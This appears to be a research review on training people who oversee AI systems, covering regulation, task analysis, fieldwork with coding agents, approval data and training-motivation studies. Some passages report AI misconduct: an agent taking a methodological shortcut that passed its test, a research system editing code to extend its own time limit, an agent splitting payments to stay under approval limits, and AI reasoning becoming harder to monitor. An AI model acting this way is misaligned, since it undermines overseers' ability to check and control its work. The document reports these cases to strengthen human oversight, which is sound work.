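California's rules for companies testing automated vehicles on public roads are much more concrete. Under the version that took effect in 2018, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles began revising in 2025, a test driver sits in the vehicle and must be ready to take over. The company must teach drivers the limits of the system they will test and give them behind-the-wheel instruction on it. It must also provide defensive driving training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

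This is closer to practice with system failures than anything in the AI Act or the federal memorandum, but it mainly teaches driving skills. A driver who can recover from a skid may still be slow to notice that the system has not detected a cyclist.

The 2018 rules were vaguer about remote operators, who monitor driverless test vehicles from elsewhere. Companies had to maintain a training programme and certify that each operator had completed enough training to do the job safely. Remote operators arguably need more detailed rules than test drivers, given that the European railway trainees struggled to stay aware of what was around their trains.

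### What the rules leave out

The table sorts these requirements under the four areas, then shows whether each set of rules requires three things that matter especially for a rarely used skill.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | California test rules (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs analysis | Lists five abilities; literacy measures must fit staff and context | Leaves the details to agencies | Training must fit the system and the driver's experience |
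| Antecedent conditions | "Necessary competence" | No specific entry requirement | Licence and driving record for test drivers |
| Training methods | "Necessary training" | "Sufficient" training | Instruction and practice in the vehicle for test drivers |
| Post-training conditions | Authority, support, incident reports, logs | Continued oversight and monitoring | Reports of collisions and of takeovers |
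| Practice on failures | Not specified | Not specified | Hazard recovery for test drivers |
| Refresher training | Not specified | No fixed interval | Not specified |
| Proof of performance | None for individual overseers | Assessment, with no set standard | Completion of training |

None of the rules covers trainees' motivation or confidence, or how an employer presents the course. They leave a larger gap after training. The AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support at work, but it does not require employers to provide the practice overseers miss when a reliable system rarely needs them to intervene. Airlines and nuclear plants, by contrast, must regularly retrain and retest their operators.

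Lawmakers have a reasonable case for leaving the details of training open, because overseers' jobs differ. Someone supervising an automated vehicle may need to stay alert for long periods, while someone checking credit scores may need training in ethical reasoning. A single syllabus would suit neither, and Article 26 deliberately leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Lawmakers could still require proof that overseers perform well without prescribing a syllabus, as long as someone can work out how to measure that performance.

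### Why compliance is hard to test

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found that the requirement for awareness of automation bias will be challenging to enforce. An inspector can check that an overseer has read a warning about the bias, but it is harder to check whether the overseer remembers it while working. Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act's focus on providers, which they think does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider that includes a warning in its manual still can't stop a customer from giving reviewers only thirty seconds per case.

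Enforcing the wider oversight duties is difficult too. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box and still have overseers who miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers monitor a system for a set time and test whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly.

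The second approach tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since both the system and the staff change. Langer and colleagues favour combining the two approaches, for example with a checklist followed by an empirical test where the answers are unclear. Their position paper gives no data on how well either approach works.

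Empirical testing is even harder because serious errors are rare. At the rates in the worked example, an inspector who watched the invoice clerk for a week would see 1,000 decisions and have an 82% chance of seeing no serious error. A useful test therefore needs seeded failures. Even then, if the clerk catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%, which covers both a mediocre overseer and an excellent one. Pooling results across a team would measure the employer's training more precisely, but not any one clerk's performance. The inspector would also have to keep the test unannounced to measure typical performance.

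Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an employer could justify after the fact whatever it had done. The uncertainty may also discourage small businesses from using AI, since many can't afford a compliance department. Veronika Lazar, who co-wrote the paper, works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, so people in government are at least aware of the problem.

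### Draft standards as a partial answer

No regulator appears to have replied directly to these arguments. EU lawmakers did acknowledge in the Omnibus that delays in preparing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission's planned guidelines will cover both Article 14 and Article 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guideline, AESIA (2025), with practical recommendations to use until the European standards are ready.

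The most relevant of those standards is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which includes a part on human oversight, in August and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and training material for overseers. For biometric identification, it also covers how competent the human reviewers must be and how to keep them independent of each other. Refresher training and practice on failures do not appear in any of the clause headings.

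The clause on testing comes closest to answering Laux and Ruschemeier, but it may not cover the people who do the overseeing. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from BSI, the British standards body, says the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider would probably test its product on a sample of users. That could reveal a misleading display, but not whether a customer's hiring manager still notices transcription errors two years later.

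The standard could also give employers something more specific than "necessary competence" to train people towards. VDE, the German engineering association, expected in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the standard would cover competency requirements for customers' overseers, which providers would include in their instructions for use.

ISO/IEC is also developing an international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reached the draft stage in November 2025 and applies to organisations of all types. As its title indicates, it offers guidance, so following it would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

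The World Economic Forum article goes further, proposing that overseers be required to show that they can override the system and to practice regularly doing the work without it, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Requiring both would address two of the gaps in the table, but would take some working time. Practice without the AI system teaches people the underlying job, not how the system fails, so overseers would still need separate practice at catching its errors.

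## Fieldwork and task analysis: what overseers need to learn

The AI Act requires overseers to have "the necessary competence" and leaves employers to work out what that is. The way to find out is a needs analysis, which Salas and Cannon-Bowers considered more art than science. The evidence on people who oversee AI agents is limited and mostly dates from 2025 and 2026, but researchers have begun to watch these people at work, interview them and count what they approve.

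### A cognitive task analysis for the invoice clerk

The hard part of the clerk's job is knowing which of the day's 200 payments deserve a second look. A list of duties (open the payment, compare it with the invoice and the order, then approve, change or refuse it) would leave that out, so it would be nearly useless for training. Analysts use cognitive task analysis to identify this kind of knowledge. Methods vary, but most follow roughly the same steps.

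The analyst starts by choosing incidents. For the clerk, these should include serious errors that somebody caught, errors that nobody noticed until a supplier complained, and false alarms. The missed errors matter because the errors people catch tend to have obvious signs, so a course based only on those would teach trainees to notice what clerks already notice.

Next, the analyst interviews skilled clerks. Each clerk describes one incident from start to finish, then goes through it again with the agent's records open, stopping wherever they made a judgment. The analyst asks what they saw at that point, what they had expected to see, what else could have explained it, and what a new colleague would probably have done. Experts often can't explain how they know something, and people remember their successes as neater than they were. It helps to check the story against the records and to have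 the clerk think aloud while working through a few new cases.

The analyst extracts the decision points from the interviews, along with the cues that matter at each one. The analyst should then check those cues against correct cases, because a sign of fraud that also appears on many genuine invoices will produce many false alarms. Suppose clerks mention new bank details, which the records show on 90% of forged invoices and 2% of genuine ones. In the earlier worked example, only about 1 payment in 50,000 involves a forged invoice. At that rate, every 50,000 payments would include about 1,000 genuine invoices with new bank details and, on average, 0.9 forged ones. A clerk who refused them all would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

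Suppose the clerks also check who asked for the change. Among invoices with new bank details, the request came from an unfamiliar email address for 80% of the forgeries but only 0.2% of the genuine invoices. That leaves about 0.7 forgeries and 2 genuine invoices, so roughly one in four is forged. New bank details are a reason to look up the request, and an unfamiliar address is then a reason to hold the payment and telephone the supplier. A good clerk may do this without realising there are two steps, and a plain list of warning signs would not show their order.

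Finally, the analyst turns the results into training objectives that state the situation, what the trainee should do and how well. For example, a trainee reviews 100 payments at normal speed, including 6 with new bank details, one of them forged. The trainee should check who requested the change in all 6 and hold the forged one. An objective such as "knows the signs of invoice fraud" is too vague to test.

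Gaube and colleagues list cues an analyst could ask about for almost any AI system. The cues include outputs outside the usual range, breaches of the field's rules, disagreement with a reliable outside source, and signs that people are using the system in conditions unlike those it was trained for. The list is too general to teach from, but it could jog an expert's memory.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

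*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives some of the most concrete published examples of such cues. The report, written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory team tests how well coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks, like running an analysis or drawing a plot. It runs the agents under fixed conditions, then examines their outputs, logs and failures.

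These scientists spend much of their time working out why an agent's run went wrong, and few other people have had as much practice at it. They are not overseers in the usual sense, though, because they test agents instead of supervising them in live use, and they presumably have far more time per case than the invoice clerk.

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight has four components:

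- **Knowledge:** understanding what the agent can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** being able to see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- **Control:** being able to direct its work, for example by limiting which tools and data it can use.
- **Intervention:** stepping in early enough to pause, redirect or undo what it is doing.

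They argue that intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. The builders of the systems they observed mostly focused on intervention and sometimes control. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

They also describe three practices: auditing after the agent has finished, monitoring while it works, and steering before it starts.

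In the auditing example, an agent had to use a laboratory's films of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly's data to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. Ryo, the lead researcher (a pseudonym), called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

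Nobody could have caught this by checking the answer, so an overseer of this kind of work needs to know the accepted method and be able to trace a result back to the steps behind it. Tracing everything would take too long, so an auditor also has to learn which parts of a record to open. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading.

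Ryo's method of monitoring took less work. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked that one line rose as the other fell. If the lines didn't move in opposite directions, something had gone wrong before the labelling began. The check took seconds and relied on a fact about flies rather than about the agent.

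This check would not catch every error. Counting starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video. The lines still alternate and the plot looks fine, so finding the error requires another check, such as comparing a few labels with the video. Passi and Singh present this as real-time monitoring, which is a bit of a stretch because the team does not watch agents continuously, though the cue would be just as useful to someone who did.

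Steering came up in a debate about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones took more work to write and risked doing the interesting part of the task for it. In one small experiment, detailed instructions slightly improved the agent's performance but made it more expensive to run. An overseer faces a similar choice, because spelling out every step makes errors less likely but uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

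Steering also includes setting limits on what an agent may do, and these limits can fail too. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments exceeded their time limit. Instead of making the experiments faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Overseers should therefore learn to put limits where the agent can't change them.

The fieldwork shows how some failures look to the people involved, but not how common they are. Passi and Singh report no error rates, and their cases could only include failures that somebody noticed. People at the laboratory may well have missed others.

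### What people do without training

Most new overseers will not start with Ryo's habits, and the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* give some idea of what they do instead. Twelve people with grading experience, in groups of three, received 82 student answers that an AI system had marked. They had 20 minutes to check the marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer and asked them to think about how they would do the job in future.

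Most participants began by re-marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's. They soon realised that they could not finish, and that even if they could, the system would have saved them no work. One participant knew that the job was oversight, but said that the exam layout had brought back "old habits". Experience of marking should help people recognise errors, but it apparently also encouraged them to redo the marking instead of overseeing the system.

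On reflection, the groups suggested checking only some of the answers, namely those with full marks or none and unusual ones, because they expected the system to do worse on these. One group wanted to protect students who would fail because of an overly strict mark. Other suggestions were to check the easiest or most fun answers, which would make the work more pleasant but is not a promising way to find errors.

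The participants wanted four things from an oversight interface: a clear role, insight into how the system reaches its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and the AI system. Some of their designs would change the job quite a lot. Two groups deliberately left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Another added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange student answers, mainly for fun, but an employer could use something similar to collect training cases.

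The participants thought checking everything was ineffective, but nobody measured how many marking errors each strategy found. Their view is plausible at 15 seconds per answer but might be wrong at two minutes. Overseers who check only suspicious cases will not discover new kinds of error, so they should also check a few cases at random.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use agents at work. Before an agent started a task, the developers set limits and planned the task with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the results. None of the five abilities in Article 14 of the AI Act is really about setting up a task well, so a course based only on the Act would leave out much of what these developers do.

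The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar habit of treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. It also cites research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate.

A task analysis should record these misleading cues along with the good ones, because trainees will arrive already using them. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group passed its test, so trainees need to learn what a passing test leaves unchecked. They should still use test results, since tests catch many errors.

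Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That may be reasonable for people with many tasks to supervise, but the interviews can't show how many errors they miss as a result. The study also does not independently confirm the laboratory fieldwork, because Samir Passi worked on both.

### What usage records show

Usage records cover far more people than interviews do, but reveal less about what those people were thinking. Much of the published data concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%.

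Anthropic thinks this reflects a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, knowing when to interrupt is a skill people develop through use, and a course might teach it sooner. But the same figures could come from people who have become complacent about most of the work and impatient with the rest, because frequencies alone don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

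Another analysis of Claude Code suggests what kind of knowledge matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate how much expertise users showed in the task at hand, regardless of their job titles, in about 400,000 sessions. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because they know exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

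In sessions that ran into trouble, novices achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 4% of the time, compared with 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, while the other groups abandoned 5–7%. Occupation mattered less. Across all sessions, people in software jobs achieved this kind of success 30% of the time and people in other jobs 26%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate, so overseers may need only a working knowledge of the field.

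This evidence is only suggestive. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users may have sounded more expert simply because things were going well. Passing tests also counted as evidence of success, so a result like the one-fly average might have counted as a success. Users can also complete a task with an agent without catching its errors.

Expertise may not protect people from an agent's influence. In the randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used an agent for a realistic statistical analysis. 86% of the time, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes. But because the agent's preference was random, the option's merits can't easily explain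 that much agreement. Overseers may need practice at noticing when there is a choice to make, and at forming a view before they read the agent's.

### Knowledge, skills and attitudes

Overseers also need to know what kinds of failure to look for. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. For the invoice agent, a mistake might be paying the wrong amount, and an unauthorised action might be editing a supplier's record without permission. Splitting a payment to stay under an approval limit would be an unsanctioned strategy, and each smaller payment could look correct.

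The table combines these kinds of failure with what the fieldwork, workshops and usage data suggest overseers need.

| | Domain knowledge | How AI fails | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The accepted method, and facts that any correct result must fit | Common mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies; what tests leave unchecked | Which actions someone can stop or undo, how quickly, and who has the authority |
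| Skills | Finding a quick check that would expose a bad result; judging which errors would do most harm | Tracing a result back to its steps; noticing choices the agent has made; deciding which cases to check | Setting limits before the agent starts; interrupting, correcting or referring a case in time |
| Attitudes | Caring how the agent got a result, even when it looks right | Continuing to look for errors after a long run of correct work | Accepting some false alarms; treating the job as oversight, not as doing the task again |

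For a person analysis, an employer can compare the table with what each overseer already knows and can do. The hiring manager from the earlier example knows how to judge applicants and mostly needs the middle column. A clerk hired straight into overseeing the invoice agent may never have matched invoices by hand and would need to start with the first column. The colleague who reviews flagged sessions the next morning needs to be especially good at tracing results but has less need to know how to interrupt the agent.

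The attitudes have the weakest support. They are mostly inferred from what went wrong in the workshops and case studies, and nobody has shown that teaching them makes overseers better at the job. Motivation is a separate problem, since a person can have all the skills in the table and still not bother to use them.

### Finding experts to interview

Cognitive task analysis relies on experts, and oversight of AI agents has very few. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers how experienced they felt, rather than how long they had used agents, because the technology was so new. Experience may also be a poor guide to skill, as the results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggested.

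Even where experts exist, they may not want to talk. Confidentiality agreements and competition made people at other firms reluctant to take part, so 12 of the 17 developers in the study worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. An employer can interview its own staff without this problem, but it will struggle to learn from failures at other companies.

An employer could give its overseers the same set of seeded failures and interview whoever does best. Twenty cases are too few to certify a person, as the earlier calculation showed, but would be enough for choosing whom to interview. The employer could also interview two people who each have part of the expertise. For example, a clerk who spent years matching invoices by hand and an engineer who has read hundreds of failed agent runs could go through an incident together, each explaining what the other would miss.

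The analyst might not need experts. If ten people review the same faulty payment and three catch it, the analyst can use their records to find what those three opened and the other seven did not. This should work well for silent defects, which people can miss because they never look at the right evidence.

### Cues that expire

A task analysis of a cockpit can stay useful for years because the aircraft changes slowly, but AI agents change much faster. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. A task analysis done in October would have given too much weight to debugging by April.

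Cues can also disappear. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected, as they report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the warning. According to AISI, one AI agent often monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes out to plan them. A human overseer could use the same reasoning as a cue. If it became less informative, an overseer trained to look there for signs of trouble would find fewer, even though the agent's work was no safer. Passi and Singh already considered such explanations a poor basis for an audit because they are often incomplete or wrong.

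Some cues may stop working when models change, so an analyst can record what each cue depends on. A walking fly's legs will alternate whichever model analyses the video. The mismatch between Python and MATLAB will remain a risk as long as people use both languages, although better agents may handle it correctly more often. A cue that depends on one model's outputs, such as a phrase that tends to appear when its answer is a guess, might not work after the next release. Courses should spend most of their time on the cues that are likely to last and put the others on a reference sheet that is easy to replace.

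The analysis also needs a quick check with each new release. The biology team designs its tasks so that it can rerun them on new versions of an agent, and an employer could do the same with its collection of past failures. If the new agent no longer makes an error, trainees need less practice at finding it. Rerunning old tasks will not reveal entirely new kinds of failure, so somebody still has to read a sample of the new agent's ordinary work.

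### When to redesign the job instead

A needs analysis can also show that training is the wrong remedy. One test is to give the best overseer available a case with a known failure and unlimited time to find it. If they can't, the necessary information is probably missing, and the employer should change the display or the records. If they find it in twenty minutes but the job allows only thirty seconds, the employer should reduce the workload or have people check fewer cases more thoroughly. Training is most promising when a skilled overseer can find the failure under normal working conditions and others can't.

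The job of approving an agent's actions one at a time may need redesign. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. In one request to each tester, the researchers replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

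People are unlikely to forget what a dangerous command looks like during one session, so the decline suggests lapses in attention. A lesson on dangerous commands would probably do little to fix that. Anthropic's remedy was "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having them approve every command as well would have added very little.

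Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. It does not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the study, which makes a high hit rate less meaningful. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Because nobody had trained them to review commands, the study can't rule out that training would have helped.

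Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those plans were presumably rejected because the user preferred a different approach, not because they found an error. Still, an employer might do better to have people review a few plans and consequential actions carefully than to ask them for hundreds of small approvals.

Some of the job would remain after such a redesign. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person who takes over is then out of practice and working in unusual conditions, much as Bainbridge described.

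## Surveys and correlational studies: who is trained and how they are prepared

A task analysis identifies what overseers need to learn, but not who will learn it well or what might discourage them. Those questions concern antecedent conditions, which researchers have mostly studied by measuring trainees before a course and checking which measurements correlate with good results later. Hardly any of these studies involve overseers.

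### Ability

*Toward an Integrative Theory of Training Motivation* (Colquitt, LePine and Noe, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 20 years of studies. *The transfer of training* reports its corrected correlation between cognitive ability and transfer as 0.43. If both are normally distributed, about 64% of trainees with above-average ability would also show above-average transfer, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of this size is useful for choosing among hundreds of applicants, but a weak basis for predicting how one person will do.

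Salas and Cannon-Bowers were more cautious about ability, because many jobs also depend on physical skill or motivation. Ability should help an invoice clerk learn cues and trace a payment back through the agent's records. It is less clear whether ability helps the clerk keep looking after eight months of correct invoices, and studies of people who use their training every week can't show whether it does.

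Job knowledge may make up for some differences in ability. In a 1995 study that Salas and Cannon-Bowers describe, general ability improved trainees' performance on samples of the work by helping them acquire job knowledge. An employer might therefore learn more by asking applicants about invoices than by giving them an intelligence test.

### Confidence

Self-efficacy, the belief that one can do a particular task, is also associated with better transfer. But *The transfer of training* cites two findings that, although not specifically about transfer, should worry anyone training overseers. A 2007 meta-analysis found that self-efficacy predicted performance in simple jobs and tasks, but not in moderately or very complex ones. Vancouver and Kendall (2006) found that, within individuals, higher self-efficacy was associated with lower motivation and worse performance. They suggested that people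 who feel ready for a challenge may put less effort into it.

More confident people can perform better than others in their group even if each person performs worse when they feel more confident. The students who know most in a class are usually more confident and get better marks, but any of them may do worst on an exam they didn't revise for because they felt too sure of themselves. A survey that measures each trainee once can detect only the pattern across the group. That pattern doesn't show that confidence improves performance, because people who are good at something often know it. An employer who boosted everyone's confidence because of this correlation could make every overseer less careful.

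The pattern within individuals is probably more relevant to oversight. Checking takes effort, and a clerk who is sure they would notice a forged invoice has less reason to open the supplier's record. Experience on the job will rarely fix this kind of overconfidence, but some recent trials have tested tutorials meant to correct it.

Overseers do need some kinds of confidence. For example, a clerk has to be willing to hold a payment when a manager wants it sent by five o'clock. Since self-efficacy is specific to a task, a course could try to raise trainees' confidence in stepping in while giving them a realistic idea of how many errors they miss. Showing them what share of seeded failures they caught would be a simple way to give them that idea.

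### Goals and motivation

People with a mastery orientation, who want to become competent, tend to transfer more of what they learn. The meta-analysis *Stability or change?* pooled 17 studies with 2,917 participants and found a correlation of 0.40. It split performance orientation into wanting to look good, which had almost no correlation with transfer (0.02), and wanting to avoid looking bad, which had a slightly negative one (−0.12). *Is it time to update and expand training motivation theory?* (Chung, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) updated the theory with 167 studies and added goal orientation, which Colquitt and colleagues had left out of their model.

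The small negative correlation could well be larger for overseers. A false alarm annoys colleagues immediately, while a miss may never come to light, so approving a doubtful payment is the safe choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid criticism. A salesperson with the same fear can't hide poor results as easily, because everyone can see the sales figures. This is speculation, but an employer could check it by measuring trainees' goal orientation before a course and comparing it with how readily they flag seeded failures afterwards.

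Colquitt and colleagues found that motivation also helped explain training outcomes, even after they accounted for ability. The concept is loose, though, and *Re-examination of Motivation in Learning Contexts* counts five types of motivation in this research, drawn from three theories. *The transfer of training* offers a more practical account, in which trainees, to be motivated, have to believe that they can learn the material, that learning it will change how they perform, and that performing better will lead to something they value. Overseers may well doubt the last two because they get so little feedback.

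Colquitt also found that older workers had lower motivation and learned less on average. This matters for choosing overseers because, if Bainbridge was right, the best candidates are people who once did the job by hand, and many of them will be older. Salas and Cannon-Bowers advised treating the finding carefully, partly because the design of the training may explain it. An employer would do better to adapt the course than to pass over experienced people.

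### Calling a course remedial or advanced

Some of the evidence on how an employer presents a course is experimental. In his dissertation, *Pre-Training Context Effects*, which has the same title as his 1995 article, Quiñones (1993) trained 163 students on a computer-based air defence task. He told some that their scores on an earlier test had placed them in a remedial programme, and others that their scores had placed them in an advanced one. He had actually assigned them at random, so differences in ability could not explain differences between the groups.

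The label's effect on students' attitudes before training depended on their individual characteristics, so an employer shouldn't expect one label to suit everyone. Students who were more motivated to learn also performed better. That result is a correlation, because Quiñones randomly assigned the labels but not the motivation.

The students had no job at stake, so an overseer might take a remedial label more personally. Otherwise there is little reason to think framing works differently for oversight, since it acts before training begins and doesn't depend on how often people later use the skill. But if an employer tests overseers with seeded failures and sends only the worst performers on a course, everyone will know the course is remedial, however the employer describes it. Training the whole team at regular intervals avoids this.

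Salas and Cannon-Bowers also cite a 1992 study with similar results, in which the researcher described training as an "opportunity". Employers could describe overseers' training the same way, but overseers would have to believe it. Someone who expects to spend the next two years approving payments may reasonably doubt that the training is an opportunity.

### Experts and AI advice

Employers may prefer domain experts as overseers because experts can judge the work for themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). Everyone took a short lesson on praising students effectively and then judged whether tutors' responses met the standard. They judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, one without AI and four with suggestions from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023). The researchers arranged for 80% of the suggestions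 to be right.

The table shows how often people made the wrong decision. The figures with AI are averages of the four AI conditions.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Others, no AI | Others, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Cases where the AI was right | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |

Both the tutors and the novices accepted some of the AI's wrong suggestions. The tutors accepted fewer of them but also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Chen and colleagues describe this as novices relying on the AI too much and experts too little. With the AI, the tutors were right 72% of the time and the novices 75%. Both groups would have been right more often if they had accepted every suggestion.

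A signal detection analysis suggests that the tutors were more willing than the others to disagree with the AI, but no better at knowing when to. If rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, the tutors had a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. The others had rates of 20% and 11%. Both pairs give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.4, which is very low. This is a rough calculation from group averages.

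Readiness to disagree can still be worthwhile if missed errors are harmful enough. At these rates, the tutors' habits would do less harm overall if accepting a wrong suggestion were at least about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which seems plausible in medicine or hiring. But at the base rate in the earlier worked example, accepting a wrong suggestion would have to be more than 3,000 times as bad.

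The study is weak evidence about experts in general. Without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the others (70% and 71% correct), so they may not have had much relevant expertise. Perhaps the short lesson taught the others most of what they needed, which would be encouraging for training. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), and the groups probably differed in other ways. Researchers can't assign ten years of experience at random, so comparisons between experts and novices nearly always have this problem.

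Written explanations from the AI made people follow it more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Experts such as the hiring manager should therefore practise on a mix of cases, including some where the AI gives a convincing reason for a bad answer and others where its answer is correct.

### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Chen's participants each spent only a few seconds on a case, whereas *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed overseers for long enough to see how the work affected them. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each week, alongside their teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised chats and gave feedback on at least five. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

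They looked at five characteristics of the work: whether it was stimulating, gave a sense of mastery, allowed autonomy, connected the tutors with other people, and was tolerable. Autonomy and workload caused few complaints, but the tutors found the task repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". The tutors also didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it, and used it only once to change the assistant.

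It was also unclear what the tutors were trying to achieve. One tutor realised they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Only one tutor's ratings of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, although people usually feel more capable as they practise.

In week 9 the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | Intended use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing which chats to review, for example by length | Seven tutors valued the control; the work became more varied |
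| Peer sharing | Posting a chat for other tutors to discuss | Gave the tutors a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on one's own reviews | Useful, but one tutor wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Coming back to a chat | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise chats with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Writing to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | A more direct way to intervene, but students couldn't reply |
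| Revised AI behaviour | Seeing earlier feedback take effect | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |

Ratings of mastery then rose for seven of the eight tutors. But in the second workshop, the tutors were still unsure what their feedback achieved, lacked a shared goal and felt cut off from the students. Their ratings of connection with other people mostly stayed the same or fell, although they liked peer sharing. The researchers suspect that peer sharing made the tutors notice what they had been missing.

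According to the researchers, no interface could have fixed the unclear goal, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. A course couldn't fix it either, because the instructor would need the same decision.

Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the work more worthwhile. The researchers warn that overseers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards. These overseers may also lose some of their original expertise, as has happened in other jobs.

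The study had only eight tutors, no comparison group and about three weeks of using the new interface, so it can't establish that the changes caused the improvements. The busy end of term may also have affected the later ratings. The researchers examined how the work felt, not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so more satisfied tutors may not have been better overseers.

### How the job can undo the training

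The tutors' complaints matter for training because people's experience of a job affects what they expect from a course about it. Lead Read Today, a management publication from Ohio State University, similarly concludes from Chung's meta-analysis that managers who want staff to be motivated to learn should first make sure those staff feel committed to and involved in their work.

Boredom could undermine a refresher course before it begins. The tutors brought up the oversight task less and less at their weekly meetings as the term went on. A bored overseer may well see another day of training as more of the same chore. It would probably help to vary the work first, for example by letting overseers choose some of the cases they review.

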